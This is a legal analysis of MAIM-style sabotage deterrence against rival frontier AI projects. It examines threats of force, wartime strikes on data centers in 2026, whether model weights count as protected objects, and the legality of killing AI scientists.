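Before 1945, governments treated ultimatums and massed troops as ordinary tools of diplomacy, as Kleczkowska (2023) describes in *Threats of Force and International Law*. The UN Charter banned threats of force without defining them. In 1963 Ian Brownlie defined a threat as a government's express or implied promise to use force unless another government accepts its demands, and lawyers still use his definition. A threat is unlawful if the promised force would be unlawful.

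The International Court of Justice adopted the substance of this formula in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. It gave two examples of illegal threats, which were threatening force to obtain another state's territory and threatening force to make a state "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths". The second example comes close to describing MAIM, because building a frontier model with government backing is a political and economic path. The judges added that no government before them, including those that defended nuclear deterrence, had argued that a state may threaten force it could not lawfully use.

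The same formula makes some threats lawful. A state under armed attack may threaten to fight back, and a state that the Security Council has authorized to use force may threaten force before using it. State A's position therefore depends mostly on whether it could claim self-defense. On most readings, it could not while State B was only training a model.

Kleczkowska argues that the ban on threats is weaker than the ban on force, because it binds states only by treaty and is neither custom nor a peremptory norm. The Nicaragua case counts against her claim about custom, because the court could apply only customary law there and still examined whether the United States had made an unlawful threat. Her claim about peremptory status matters more to State A. If the ban on threats is not peremptory, a government could at least try to plead necessity for a threat, though it would have to prove the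 same grave and imminent peril as for sabotage.

### What counts as a threat

Nicaragua complained that the United States had tried to intimidate it by holding military exercises with Honduras near the Nicaraguan border, with American warships offshore. The court was not satisfied that the exercises, in the circumstances, amounted to an unlawful threat, and it barely explained why. In the Corfu Channel case, it had also declined to condemn Britain for sending warships past Albania in 1946 with their crews at action stations. Albania had fired on British ships a few months earlier, and the judges accepted that Britain might want to discourage it from firing again.

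An arbitration tribunal was much stricter in *Guyana/Suriname*, its 2007 award on a maritime boundary. In June 2000 an oil rig working under a Guyanese license was preparing to drill in waters that both countries claimed. Two Surinamese patrol boats arrived around midnight, shone searchlights on the rig and ordered the crew to leave within 12 hours or "face the consequences". The crew decided they had no choice and left.

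The Surinamese officer in charge later testified that he would "definitely not have used force". He had no orders to use it and no suitable weapons, and he had extended the deadline to 24 hours when the rig asked for more time. The tribunal still found an explicit threat that force might be used, and it relied mainly on what the rig's staff had understood. It accepted that a state may use necessary and reasonable force to enforce its laws at sea, but thought this incident looked more like a threat of military action. It also rejected Suriname's argument that the order was a countermeasure against illegal drilling, because a countermeasure may not involve a threat of force.

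Two parts of this reasoning would count against State A. Suriname never said what the consequences would be, so vague wording may not protect a government whose meaning is clear from the circumstances. Suriname also lost even though its officer did not intend to use force, which suggests that a bluff can be unlawful. The award is only one decision, however, and International Law Observer's *Guyana Suriname Arbitration under the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention* calls the tribunal's decision to rule on the UN Charter controversial, since its authority came from the law of the sea. Suriname also paid no compensation for the breach, because Guyana had not proved its losses.

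Most scholars and governments agree that a threat must be credible. Kleczkowska lists the evidence they consider, including the speaker's past conduct, its military power, its relations with the target and any preparations for an attack. The same statement may be a threat from a neighbor that has just moved its missiles but not from a weak and distant country. Threats usually include a demand, but "we will attack you" is a threat without one.

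An unannounced plan is not a threat, because it puts no pressure on anyone. The United States could hold the scenario exercise that CNAS recommends without breaking this rule. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang did not make a threat by publishing MAIM either, since they do not speak for a government.

### Threats that governments tolerate

Nuclear deterrence is the obvious objection to a strict rule, since several governments have openly promised for decades to do terrible damage to any attacker. In 1996 the International Court of Justice accepted that deterrence requires a credible intention to use nuclear weapons. It held that the legality of deterrence depends on the use a state has in mind, and that a defensive threat is unlawful if carrying it out would inevitably be unnecessary or disproportionate. The parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons went further in June 2022, declaring that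 any threat to use them violates international law, though *Nuclear Threats Under International Law Part I* concludes that the legal position is still uncertain.

Deterrence by sabotage is less like nuclear deterrence than the name MAIM suggests. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate if it is attacked, whereas under MAIM, State A would threaten to act against a rival for what it built. This is closer to threatening to bomb any country that starts to develop nuclear weapons, and the tolerance of ordinary deterrence does not extend to such a threat.

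Romana Sadurska argued in 1988 that the law should not treat threats and force alike, because a threat does less damage than an attack and can settle a dispute that would otherwise end in one. In his 2007 book surveying crises since the Charter, Nikolas Stürchler found that states rarely react to threats as they do to force. The reaction to President Trump's 2017 promise of "fire and fury" against North Korea fits their account. Neither government accused the other of violating Article 2(4), and the Security Council's resolutions on the crisis did not mention the ban on threats.

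Syria is the best example in support of Sadurska's argument. In 2013 the United States and France threatened air strikes without Security Council authorization after a chemical attack near Damascus. Syria then agreed to give up its chemical weapons, and France told the Council that the threat of strikes had produced this progress. The success was incomplete, because Syria had not declared everything it had.

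These cases show that governments often face few consequences for unlawful threats, but they are weaker evidence that such threats are lawful. States do report threats to the Security Council, which suggests they think the ban still applies. The Council has occasionally agreed with them. Roscini's *Threats of Armed Force and Contemporary International Law* (2007) cites the Council's 1986 resolution treating South Africa's threats against its neighbors as a threat to the peace. South Africa had raided Botswana the year before, a few months after threatening to invade it.

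The targets that received the least sympathy had usually already broken an important rule. North Korea was defying the Security Council's resolutions on its nuclear program, and Syria was accused of gassing civilians. State B has done nothing comparable, so State A could not count on the same tolerance for its threat.

### Four things State A might announce

State A has several ways to warn State B, and small changes in wording affect their legality. Suppose its government is considering these statements:

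- **A general doctrine:** "We will maintain the means to disable any project that could lead to superintelligence."
- **A published red line:** "We will destroy any data center that trains a model with more than 10²⁷ operations."
- **An ultimatum:** "Shut down your data center by June 1, or we will do it for you."
- **A promise to respond:** "If you attack us with this model, we will destroy the machines that run it."

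The general doctrine would probably not breach Article 2(4) by itself, because it names no country and does not mention force, and the means might be export controls or poisoned data. That could change if State B has the only such project, since everyone would then know whom State A means. In 1962 Pakistan told the Security Council that an Indian pamphlet on Kashmir was a threat because it said there was a limit to India's patience. State A's statement would sound even more threatening if State B had just found foreign malware in its cooling system. Even a threat of sabotage too minor to count as force could be unlawful intervention if State A used it to make State B change its policy.

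The red line is unlawful on almost any reading of the law, because State A is threatening to use force against something State B is entitled to do. Applying the line to every country does not change this. Yet a precise line may be safer than a vague doctrine, since State B is less likely to cross it by mistake. State A could keep the line precise and stay within the law by threatening a different consequence, such as a ban on chip exports where no treaty forbids one.

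The ultimatum most resembles the order in *Guyana/Suriname*, but it has a clearer target and comes from a more powerful state. When Britain and France sent Egypt an ultimatum during the Suez crisis of 1956, the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia called it a threat of force. The deadline would also weaken a later claim of self-defense, because a government that can wait several weeks will have trouble showing that an attack is imminent. State A could still say that it had given State B a last chance to avoid a strike.

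The promise to respond is lawful if State A means to defend itself within the usual limits. Promising to answer any hacking, however slight, with missiles would be unlawful, except perhaps on the American view that every use of force is an armed attack. State A must also intend to stop the attack, not to punish it. The 1996 opinion notes that states consider armed reprisals in peacetime unlawful. But this promise would deter State B only from using its model against State A, whereas MAIM is meant to stop State B from building the model.

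### Iran's threat to Stargate

A government has already threatened to destroy an AI data center. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran hit Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. About a month later, Iran's Revolutionary Guard named 18 technology companies as targets. Most were American, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. The list also included G42, an Emirati company, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026).

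On April 3, Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari released a video that named Stargate, a $30 billion AI campus under development in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and its partners. The video moved from a blurred satellite view of the desert to sharp night-vision footage of the site (TNW, 2026). The threat was conditional, with Iran saying it would retaliate if the United States carried out its own threats against Iranian power plants (Tarre, 2026, *Iran threat puts Stargate UAE data centre in focus*). Zolfaghari promised the "complete and utter annihilation" of American and Israeli facilities (Tom's Hardware, *Iran threatens complete and utter annihilation of OpenAI's $30B Stargate*).

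Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) argued that the threat was more than rhetoric because Iran had already struck commercial data centers, and that the danger continued under the ceasefire that followed. Help Net Security notes that the strike had not happened by June. Because of the ceasefire, this does not show whether the threat deterred the United States.

Iran had a strong claim to defend itself against the United States and Israel, because it was under attack and many governments considered that attack illegal. But Stargate is in the Emirates, and a building does not become American territory because an American company uses it. For the threat to count as a lawful promise to respond to an attack, Iran would have had to show that the Emirates had taken part in the attack, for instance by letting American forces launch strikes from its soil, and that destroying the campus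 would help to stop the attacks on Iran. Zolfaghari spoke of retaliation, which is a different purpose from stopping attacks.

UN Secretary-General Guterres and the African Union condemned Iran's attacks on neighboring states. If those attacks were unlawful, a threat to carry out another of the same kind was also unlawful. Likewise, an American threat to bomb power plants was lawful only if bombing them would have been.

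### Credibility and new doctrines

A good legal argument could make State A's threat more believable. Kleczkowska's list of evidence for credibility includes support from the public, the legislature and other countries, all of which is easier to win for a lawful strike. Britain at first restricted military cooperation with the United States in 2026, so a government that needs an ally's bases has to consider whether the ally's lawyers will object. The advantage is probably smaller for a state that can strike alone. The United States and Israel attacked Iran twice although most lawyers rejected their reasons, and no rival would now assume that legal doubts will stop them.

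The need for credibility also creates a legal problem for MAIM. State A has to convince State B that it will act, but the more convincing it is, the more clearly it makes a threat. If it softens its words to stay within the law, State B may not believe it will act.

A government might accept that its doctrine is unlawful today but announce it anyway, hoping to change the law. An open claim is better evidence of customary law than secret sabotage, but it also invites rejection. After the United States published its 2002 strategy on striking early, a UN panel and the Non-Aligned Movement both opposed the idea in writing, which left clearer evidence against it than before. Similarly, the Soviet Union claimed in 1968 that it could intervene in socialist countries to protect socialism. Other governments never accepted this claim, known as the Brezhnev Doctrine, and Moscow abandoned it two decades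 later.

The 2002 strategy had some success, since Britain and Australia later accepted a more flexible idea of imminence, though mainly for attacks by terrorist groups. A doctrine on AI would need much wider support.

### A treaty signed under threat

MAIM might also lead to a treaty. State A could threaten to bomb State B's data center unless State B agreed to limit its training runs and admit inspectors. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty procured by an unlawful threat or use of force is void. Without this rule, a government could turn an illegal threat into a binding legal right. The classic example is the Munich Agreement of 1938, which handed part of Czechoslovakia to Nazi Germany. In a 1973 treaty, West Germany and Czechoslovakia recognized that Nazi Germany had imposed the Munich Agreement under threat of force and treated it as void.

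If State B signs a treaty because of a threat of force, the whole treaty is void, including any clauses State B likes, and State B cannot validate it afterwards by going along with it. Kleczkowska explains that the threat must have been decisive but need not have been the only reason for signing, and that it may come from a third country. A vague complaint is not enough. In 1972 Iceland suggested that it had accepted a fisheries agreement under pressure from the British navy. The International Court of Justice agreed the next year that an agreement made under threat of force is void, but found that Iceland had negotiated freely.

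Economic pressure does not normally make a treaty void. At the conference that drafted the Vienna Convention, many governments wanted Article 52 to cover economic and political coercion, but others feared that states would use such a rule to escape inconvenient treaties. The delegates settled for a separate declaration condemning those kinds of pressure. If State A offered to lift its chip export ban in return for State B's signature, the treaty would therefore probably still be valid.

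Governments have not always applied Article 52 strictly. In October 1998 NATO threatened to bomb Yugoslavia over Kosovo without Security Council authorization. Yugoslavia agreed to admit international monitors, and the United States told the Council that "a credible threat of force was key" to the agreements, which is close to an admission that the threat procured them. The Council nevertheless endorsed the agreements. They collapsed within months for other reasons, and NATO began bombing in March 1999.

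A treaty limiting AI would have to last much longer, and State B could disown it once it no longer feared an attack, perhaps after finishing a model in secret. The risk is smaller if both countries fear sabotage by the other and negotiate to escape it. The Cold War's arms control treaties came out of mutual nuclear deterrence, and governments did not treat them as void. If State A has already extracted a treaty by an unlawful threat, it could withdraw the threat and ask State B to conclude a new treaty, which State B would be free to refuse.

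## When is a data center a lawful target in wartime?

If State A carries out its threat and fires missiles at State B's data center, the first missile starts an international armed conflict, even without a declaration of war. The law of armed conflict therefore covers the opening strike and everything that follows. It binds both states equally, so State B may then attack State A's data centers under the same rules.

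Until 2026, this question was mostly hypothetical. That year, attacks hit commercial data centers in the Persian Gulf, Iran, Ukraine and Russia.

### The attacks of 2026

On March 1, a day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, by Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt in Just Security, describes fires, power outages and further damage from the firefighting. A third center, in Bahrain, was also damaged, possibly because a drone hit something nearby. People across the region lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, and *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu 2026) reports that transport and logistics systems were also affected. Most of Amazon's customers recovered by using backups elsewhere. But in September, according to Mint's *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?*,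 the company said it could not restore data that customers had kept only at two of the damaged sites.

Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guard had attacked the data centers "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy forces. Lawfare reports that Iran also claimed the American military used them for intelligence analysis and war simulations. No public evidence confirms this. Klonowska and Schmitt doubt that the United States stored sensitive data there, because its rules normally require such data to stay on American soil or bases. They think any military use more likely involved running AI on the servers, because computing close to the fighting reduces delay.

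American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5. One reportedly had links to the Revolutionary Guard, according to the digital rights group SMEX. On March 11 a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a data center belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah, according to Georgia Tech. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, by Moffet and Travers of Queen's University Belfast, found too little information to judge the March 5 strikes but called Iran's strikes on Amazon likely war crimes.

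Russia began a series of strikes on Ukrainian data centers in September. A drone hit one in a Kyiv business district and killed four people in the area, and the wider attacks cut off about 100,000 households from the internet, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*. Russia said Ukrainian military intelligence had used the site. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, replied that this infrastructure transmits warnings of missile and drone attacks and is "not a military target". The Defense Ministry reported striking five centers in October, according to *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026) from Sputnik, Russia's state news agency.

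That month Ukrainian drones hit three data centers of Yandex, the Russian internet company. Yandex's traffic fell by 94 percent, according to CNA's *Ukraine’s drone strikes on Russian data centres*. The buildings also housed three supercomputers with Nvidia chips that Russia will struggle to replace, which makes this the closest wartime parallel to an attack on an AI program. Ukraine then struck a data center of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă*, relaying a report by Politico, says Ukraine meant the strikes to disrupt military planning and communications. It also cites an unnamed official who said the Ukrainians wanted to show that they could respond in kind.

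That remark is not a legal justification. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so each Yandex center had to be a military objective in its own right, whatever Russia had done in Kyiv. Milanovic and Schmitt (2026) examine both governments' justifications in *Data Centers as Military Objectives*. The pro-Russian outlet ANNA News cites them as saying that Ukraine had not confirmed any military use of the Russian centers, though it has an obvious interest in reporting that part of the article.

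### The two-part test

Under the 1977 protocol, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes "an effective contribution to military action" and destroying, capturing or disabling it offers "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Everything else is a civilian object. Buildings that serve both soldiers and civilians are often called "dual-use", but this is not a separate legal category. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but the same definition binds them as customary law.

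Klonowska and Schmitt consider the first condition fairly easy to meet. A data center meets it by storing intelligence or supporting operational planning, but not by storing personnel files on civilian park rangers. The building itself must serve the armed forces, so Amazon's contract to supply cloud computing to the Pentagon does not make every Amazon data center a target. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* applies the same principle to Ukraine's campaign against the online retailer Wildberries. An attacker must assess each target separately and cannot treat a whole company or industry as a target.

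Several justifications offered in 2026 do not address this. After a strike on a data center in Dnipro in December, the Russian military commentator Andrei Marochko told Argumenty i Fakty that such centers are lawful targets because most of their capacity supports the war. Even if that were true of Ukrainian data centers in general, it would not show how the one in Dnipro was being used.

The second condition requires a military advantage concrete enough for the attacker to identify in advance. A retired Russian colonel told the state agency Sputnik, in *Russia Strikes Data Centers to Cripple Digital Backbone of Ukraine’s Military Command* (2026), that the strikes target infrastructure underpinning the state, the military and the economy. On the usual view, only the military part counts. The United States takes the wider view that an attacker may also destroy things that sustain the enemy's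 war effort, such as oil exports that pay for it. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the strikes on Yandex had made it "easier to breathe on many social media platforms" by reducing Russian bot activity, though later reports doubted this. Either way, legal experts cited in EuroZprávy.cz's *Je to ještě legitimní cíl?* point out that hosting propaganda bots does not make a data center a lawful target.

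The table applies both conditions to four data centers during a war between State A and State B.

| State B's data center | Contribution to military action | What State A gains by destroying it | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores military intelligence | Commanders rely on the data | They lose access, unless they have copies elsewhere | Military objective, subject to a dispute about backups |
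| Runs military AI | The system finds targets or plans operations | Those operations slow down or stop | Military objective |
| Trains a general model | None yet, unless the armed forces are going to use the center or its model | A delay in a capability that State B may or may not use | Civilian, unless there is good evidence of intended military use |
| Has finished training | None now, unless it also runs the model for the armed forces | Little, if the weights are elsewhere | Civilian, unless it has a new military task |

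Lawyers disagree about the first row because data centers usually keep copies of important data elsewhere. Klonowska and Schmitt think that destroying one copy still offers a definite advantage, though a small one, and that its size matters later, when the attacker weighs it against civilian harm. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), also says that backups should not affect whether the advantage is definite. But Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach at West Point, argue in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) that if the same satellite images are stored in several places, destroying one server may offer too little advantage to make it a lawful target. Their view protects civilians better, but State A may have no way to find out how many copies exist.

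The rule in the last row is a problem for a state that wants to undo a rival's breakthrough. According to Klonowska and Schmitt, a data center is not a lawful target just because it trained a model in the past, even if that model is now used to fight the war. State A would have to attack the machines that run the model, or show that State B was about to use the old center to update it.

### Is possible future use enough?

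State B's armed forces do not use the data center yet, so it belongs in the third row. State A would have to rely on the word "purpose" in the definition, which lawyers understand to mean intended future use.

Under Klonowska and Schmitt's narrow reading of the law, a data center that armed forces are not already using can qualify as a target only if it is almost certain that they will use it. A signed order to move State B's targeting software into the building next month would probably meet this standard, but a minister's speech about AI and national strength would not.

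Alcala and Nasu would allow attacks much earlier. They think a contract for military use or military ownership of the equipment can be enough to show what the enemy intends. They say privately owned computers with exceptional processing power might also qualify, because an army could use them for battlefield simulations. They point to El Capitan, an American supercomputer that helps maintain nuclear weapons without explosive tests.

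El Capitan is a weak comparison for a commercial data center, because it belongs to a government weapons laboratory and already has a military use. If exceptional processing power were enough to show an intended military use, every center that can train a frontier model would meet the first condition as soon as a war began, including those in State A. Alcala and Nasu do warn against presuming that any kind of infrastructure is targetable, and they accept that even a very valuable computer may not qualify if the enemy has several alternatives. Their point about contracts is more persuasive, provided that the contract covers the particular building.

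A commercial data center is harder to justify as a target if State A strikes first in peacetime. Unlike an air base, which is military by nature even when no one is fighting, a data center becomes a military objective only through its role in military action, and State B is not fighting anyone before State A attacks. State A could still point to preparations for war, such as a model that was already selecting targets in State A, but it could hardly point to a training run. Preventing State B from becoming more powerful in a few years may be State A's reason for attacking, but it is not the definite military advantage that the rule requires.

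### Attacking in doubt

On the prevailing view, an attacker who is unsure whether an object is a military objective must treat it as civilian. The attacker must also do everything feasible to verify the target before attacking. Iran's first explanation, taken literally, reverses that order, because it says Iran attacked the centers to find out what they did. Klonowska and Schmitt think it more likely that Iran suspected military use and attacked without knowing whether it was right.

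Some doubt is unavoidable in war. How much an attacker may tolerate depends on the value of the target, the chance of success and the harm to civilians if the attacker is wrong. State A would therefore have to be fairly sure before destroying computers that a hospital network depends on.

Buzatu explains why such certainty is hard to get. Cloud providers move work between sites according to demand, and they hide the details from outsiders for security and commercial reasons. A military program that runs in one building in the morning may be running in another city by evening. Treating any large data center as military once an army rents some cloud capacity would reverse the presumption of civilian status where civilians rely on it most. Moffet and Travers base much of their case against Iran on the lack of public evidence that the Amazon centers had a military use. This does not quite prove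 a war crime, because attackers are judged by what they knew, and Iran may have had secret intelligence, although its public statement gives some reason to doubt this.

### When civilians depend on the same building

Suppose State B's army does run targeting software in the data center, next to the hospital network's servers. The building is now a military objective, but State A still may not cause excessive civilian harm (the rule of proportionality in armed conflict), and it must take feasible precautions to reduce any harm to civilians.

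Governments disagree about whether damage to the civilian servers counts as civilian harm. According to Klonowska and Schmitt, the United States and Israel treat the whole building as military, at least if an attacker cannot hit one part without damaging the rest. On that view, State A could ignore the loss of the hospital's servers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would require State A to count the loss of any servers it could identify as purely civilian.

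This dispute matters less for State B's hospitals than for a bank. On both views, State A must consider deaths and injuries it can foresee outside the building, including those of patients who lose critical care because hospital systems fail. Lost access to banking, however, is legally only an inconvenience unless it leads to something like severe hunger, so on the American view State A might not have to count any of the harm to the bank or its customers. Lawyers have not settled whether a system's failure without physical damage can ever count as harm by itself.

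Judges have applied proportionality to a similar kind of target. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for two senior Russian officials, Sergei Shoigu and Valery Gerasimov, over strikes on Ukraine's electricity system. WTOP reports that the judges found reasonable grounds to believe some installations were civilian. For any that may have been military objectives, the judges considered the expected civilian harm "clearly excessive". The warrants are not convictions, and Russia rejects the court's jurisdiction, but the finding shows that a target's military use does not by itself make an attack lawful.

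Moffet and Travers argue that bombing a shared data center risks being indiscriminate because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers. They rely on a Tallinn Manual rule on cyberattacks, in which an attacker may be able to disable some servers and leave others alone. The argument is weaker for a missile aimed at a single building that is itself a military objective. The better objection to such a strike is that it may cause excessive harm to civilians.

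The duty to take precautions may lead State A to choose a different weapon. If malware could cut off the army's access and leave the hospital's servers running, State A would, in the ICRC's view, have to use malware where feasible. State A might instead damage only the cooling equipment and spare the servers. The proportionality assessment also includes expected harm to the civilian engineers inside, unless they are lawful targets.

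State B also has a duty to protect its own civilians from the effects of attacks as far as feasible, for instance by keeping military and civilian computing apart. South Korea built a separate data center for its armed forces, and Amazon makes self-contained modules that the Pentagon can place away from civilian systems. If State B cannot separate the two completely, it could at least keep military computing out of buildings that serve hospitals. Klonowska and Schmitt stress in *Data Centers at War* (2026) that such peacetime decisions may determine how much danger civilians face in wartime. Even if State B neglects this duty, State A must still respect proportionality.

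### Is data an "object"?

The rules on targeting protect civilian "objects", but the treaties do not say whether data is one. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that data is not an object because it is intangible. Israel agrees, while France considers civilian data such as bank and medical records protected. The Lieber Institute's *Accountability for Cyber War Crimes* notes that the statute of the International Criminal Court does not define "object", and that Russian attackers have used more than 15 types of malware designed to destroy data and systems.

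Whether data counts as an "object" could affect whether a state may lawfully delete an AI model in wartime. Suppose that during a war State A deletes the weights of State B's general model but leaves the computers intact and working. If data is not an object, the operation may not be an "attack", and the ban on attacking civilian objects would then not protect the model. If data is an object, the weights of a civilian model are a civilian object and State A may not destroy them, but weights that State B's army uses to select targets would be a military objective.

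Data poisoning is even harder to classify because it changes data without erasing it. CCDCOE's *Military objectives* says lawyers disagree about whether manipulating data is an attack. State A could not rely on that disagreement if the corrupted model later injured civilians, because most lawyers define a cyberattack by the physical harm an operation can be expected to cause.

The dispute over whether data is an object also affects what State A must weigh when it uses missiles. Amazon permanently lost some customers' data in the Gulf, and that loss would count as civilian damage only if data is an object, though any physical harm it caused would count either way. The same missile strike could therefore be lawful on one view and disproportionate on the other.

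### Data centers in a third state

Armies sometimes store their data in other countries. According to reports that Klonowska and Schmitt cite, an Israeli intelligence unit stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands and used an OpenAI language model there. Microsoft cut off the unit's access in the autumn of 2025. Under the two-part test alone, servers that hold wartime intelligence could be a military objective in any country. But bombing the servers in the Netherlands would also be a use of force against that country, which was not fighting.

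If State B runs its military AI in State C, State A must show that the data center is a military objective and also justify attacking State C under the UN Charter. It must also respect the law of neutrality, which protects the territory of states that stay out of a war. A neutral state must not let either side use its territory as a base for operations, but under a 1907 Hague convention it need not stop them from using telegraph and telephone lines, even those of private companies. State C might argue that cloud computing is like a telephone line. The comparison is reasonable for a server that passes on messages, but much less so for one used to choose targets.

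If State C is breaching its duties as a neutral, State A should first ask it to shut the service down, which State C could do without violence. The Tallinn experts accepted that a state at war may take the steps needed to end the enemy's military use of neutral territory if the neutral government fails to do so. Lawyers still disagree about whether this older rule can permit force that the Charter would otherwise forbid.

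The Gulf strikes did not test that question. Klonowska and Schmitt conclude that Iran started an armed conflict with the Emirates and Bahrain by attacking targets there that were not American bases. After Russia's strikes in September, some Ukrainian companies began moving their data across the border, where Russia could not strike the data without attacking another country. If Ukraine's army moved its targeting systems to the same servers, the host country would have to decide whether to let them stay.

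## May a state kill another state's AI scientists?

State A might decide that the company's chief scientist is a better target than its data center. State B can copy the weights and buy more chips, but it may have only a few people who know how to design the next model. Killing the scientist in peacetime is unlawful on almost any view. If the two states are at war, whether it is lawful depends on her job and on an old disagreement about how close a civilian's work must be to the fighting before the civilian may be targeted.

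### The attacks on Iran's scientists

Most of the modern practice involves attacks on scientists in Iran's nuclear program. Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers in Tehran killed four men linked to it: Masoud Alimohammadi, Majid Shahriari, Darioush Rezaeinejad and Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan. Bombs killed three of them, and gunmen shot Rezaeinejad. Another scientist, Fereydoun Abbasi, survived a bomb on the day Shahriari died. In November 2020 a remotely operated machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's earlier weapons program.

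Iran blamed Israel for all five deaths. In *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Michael Schmitt also treats Israel as responsible for killing Fakhrizadeh and others before him. Israel claimed none of the killings at the time and offered no legal justification, so the killings are weak evidence of what states believe the law allows. The European Union called Fakhrizadeh's killing a criminal act.

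In June 2025 Israel openly killed Iranian nuclear scientists. TRT World's *Who are the top Iranian military officials and nuclear scientists killed* reports that the Israeli military said it had killed nine senior nuclear scientists and experts, while Reuters counted at least 14. Israel's ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, also said that at least 14 had been killed, according to the Bosnian newspaper Avaz's *Izraelci su ubili najmanje 14 naučnika iz iranskog nuklearnog programa*. Abbasi was among the dead. Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber, an explosives specialist, was one of the last to die. Iranian media said that an earlier strike, on June 13, had killed his 17-year-old son.

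The killings continued in the war of 2026. Salem and Shalev (2026), in *US and Israel are determined to wipe out Iran's nuclear expertise*, report that the first strikes killed Jabal Amelian, the chairman of SPND, the defense research organization Fakhrizadeh had founded. On March 28 a strike killed SPND's head of research, Ali Fouladvand, and eight other people in the same building. According to Iran International's *Research chief of Iran suspected nuclear weapons program killed in airstrikes* (2026), the eight included members of his family, and his wife had died the previous June in an attack that he survived. Israel appears to have led this campaign. Salem and Shalev call the scientists killed "countless" and give no total to compare with the figures for 2025.

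In June 2026 Iran's state broadcaster suggested that Israel was behind the death in France of Ali Ehsanian, a young Iranian AI researcher (Press TV's *Mystery surrounds death of Iranian AI pioneer in France* (2026)). The report calls the death mysterious, and Iran has an obvious interest in blaming Israel, so this is an allegation rather than an established precedent.

### The right to life in peacetime

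The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids states to take life arbitrarily. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, explained in 2018 that officials may use potentially lethal force only when it is strictly necessary to protect life or prevent serious injury from an imminent threat. The police may therefore shoot a gunman who is about to kill a hostage, but not someone who could help to kill people next year.

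A scientist's knowledge is not an imminent threat. Before her knowledge could hurt anyone in State A, the company would have to finish the model, State B's government would have to decide to use it for an attack, and someone would have to carry out the attack. State A could try to prevent the harm at each step without killing her. Zarka said that Israel had killed Iran's experts because they knew how to make nuclear weapons and were developing that knowledge further. If knowledge were enough to justify killing someone, a state could also kill a retired designer or a university lecturer.

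Governments disagree about whether the right to life protects people abroad. The covenant requires a state to respect the rights of individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States holds that both conditions must apply, which would exclude a scientist in State B. Israel also denies that the covenant applies outside its territory. The Human Rights Committee holds that a state owes the duty to anyone whose right to life its activities affect directly and foreseeably, even in territory it does not control.

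The European Court of Human Rights has moved in the same direction. In 2001 it refused to hear a case about NATO's bombing of a television station in Belgrade, because the victims were not within the NATO members' jurisdiction. But in 2021 it held Russia responsible for the death of Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian security officer whom two men had poisoned with polonium in London. The court found that the poisoners had exercised physical power and control over his life. That reasoning also applies to a secret agent who kills a scientist at home. The court's rulings do not bind the United States, China or Israel, which are not parties to the European Convention on Human Rights.

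The Human Rights Committee's reading makes more sense, because under the American reading the covenant would bar a government from murdering a scientist at home but not from sending someone to murder her abroad. Even under the American reading, State A would not be free to kill her, because it also owes duties to State B.

### The breach of sovereignty

A state may not exercise its power on another's territory without consent, and sending agents to kill someone there is an extreme breach of that rule. In 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior in Auckland harbor, killing a photographer. France and New Zealand asked the UN secretary-general to settle the dispute, and he ruled that France must apologize and pay New Zealand US$7 million. A New Zealand court had already convicted two of the agents of manslaughter. State A's agents would also risk prosecution, because soldiers'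 immunity for lawful killing applies only in war.

Lawyers disagree about whether one assassination is also a use of force under Article 2(4), and some consider it too small. In 2018, someone used a nerve agent to poison a former Russian spy, Sergei Skripal, and his daughter in Salisbury. Both survived, but British Prime Minister Theresa May still called the attack an unlawful use of force by Russia. If an assassination is a use of force, State A cannot excuse it as a countermeasure or on grounds of necessity. Even if it isn't, it cannot be a lawful countermeasure, because countermeasures may not violate fundamental human rights.

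### When civilians lose protection in war

During an armed conflict, the rules on targeting largely determine whether a killing is arbitrary. An attacker may target members of the enemy's armed forces, but the 1977 protocol protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The protocol does not define direct participation, and work that may help an army does not necessarily qualify.

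The most influential attempt to define it is the guidance that the ICRC published in 2009 after five years of meetings with experts. An act counts only if it meets three conditions:

- **Threshold of harm:** the act is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from direct attack.
- **Direct causation:** the act causes that harm in one step, or is an integral part of a particular military operation that does.
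- **Belligerent nexus:** the act is specifically designed to cause the harm in support of one side and to the detriment of the other.

Weapons scientists usually fail the second condition. The ICRC lists scientific research and design as indirect participation, along with making and transporting weapons, unless the work is an integral part of a specific operation. A researcher is not necessarily a participant even if an operation depends completely on the research. The experts agreed that workers in an ammunition factory only build up an army's capacity to do harm. An attacker therefore may not shoot them on the way to work, but may bomb the factory if the expected civilian deaths are not excessive.

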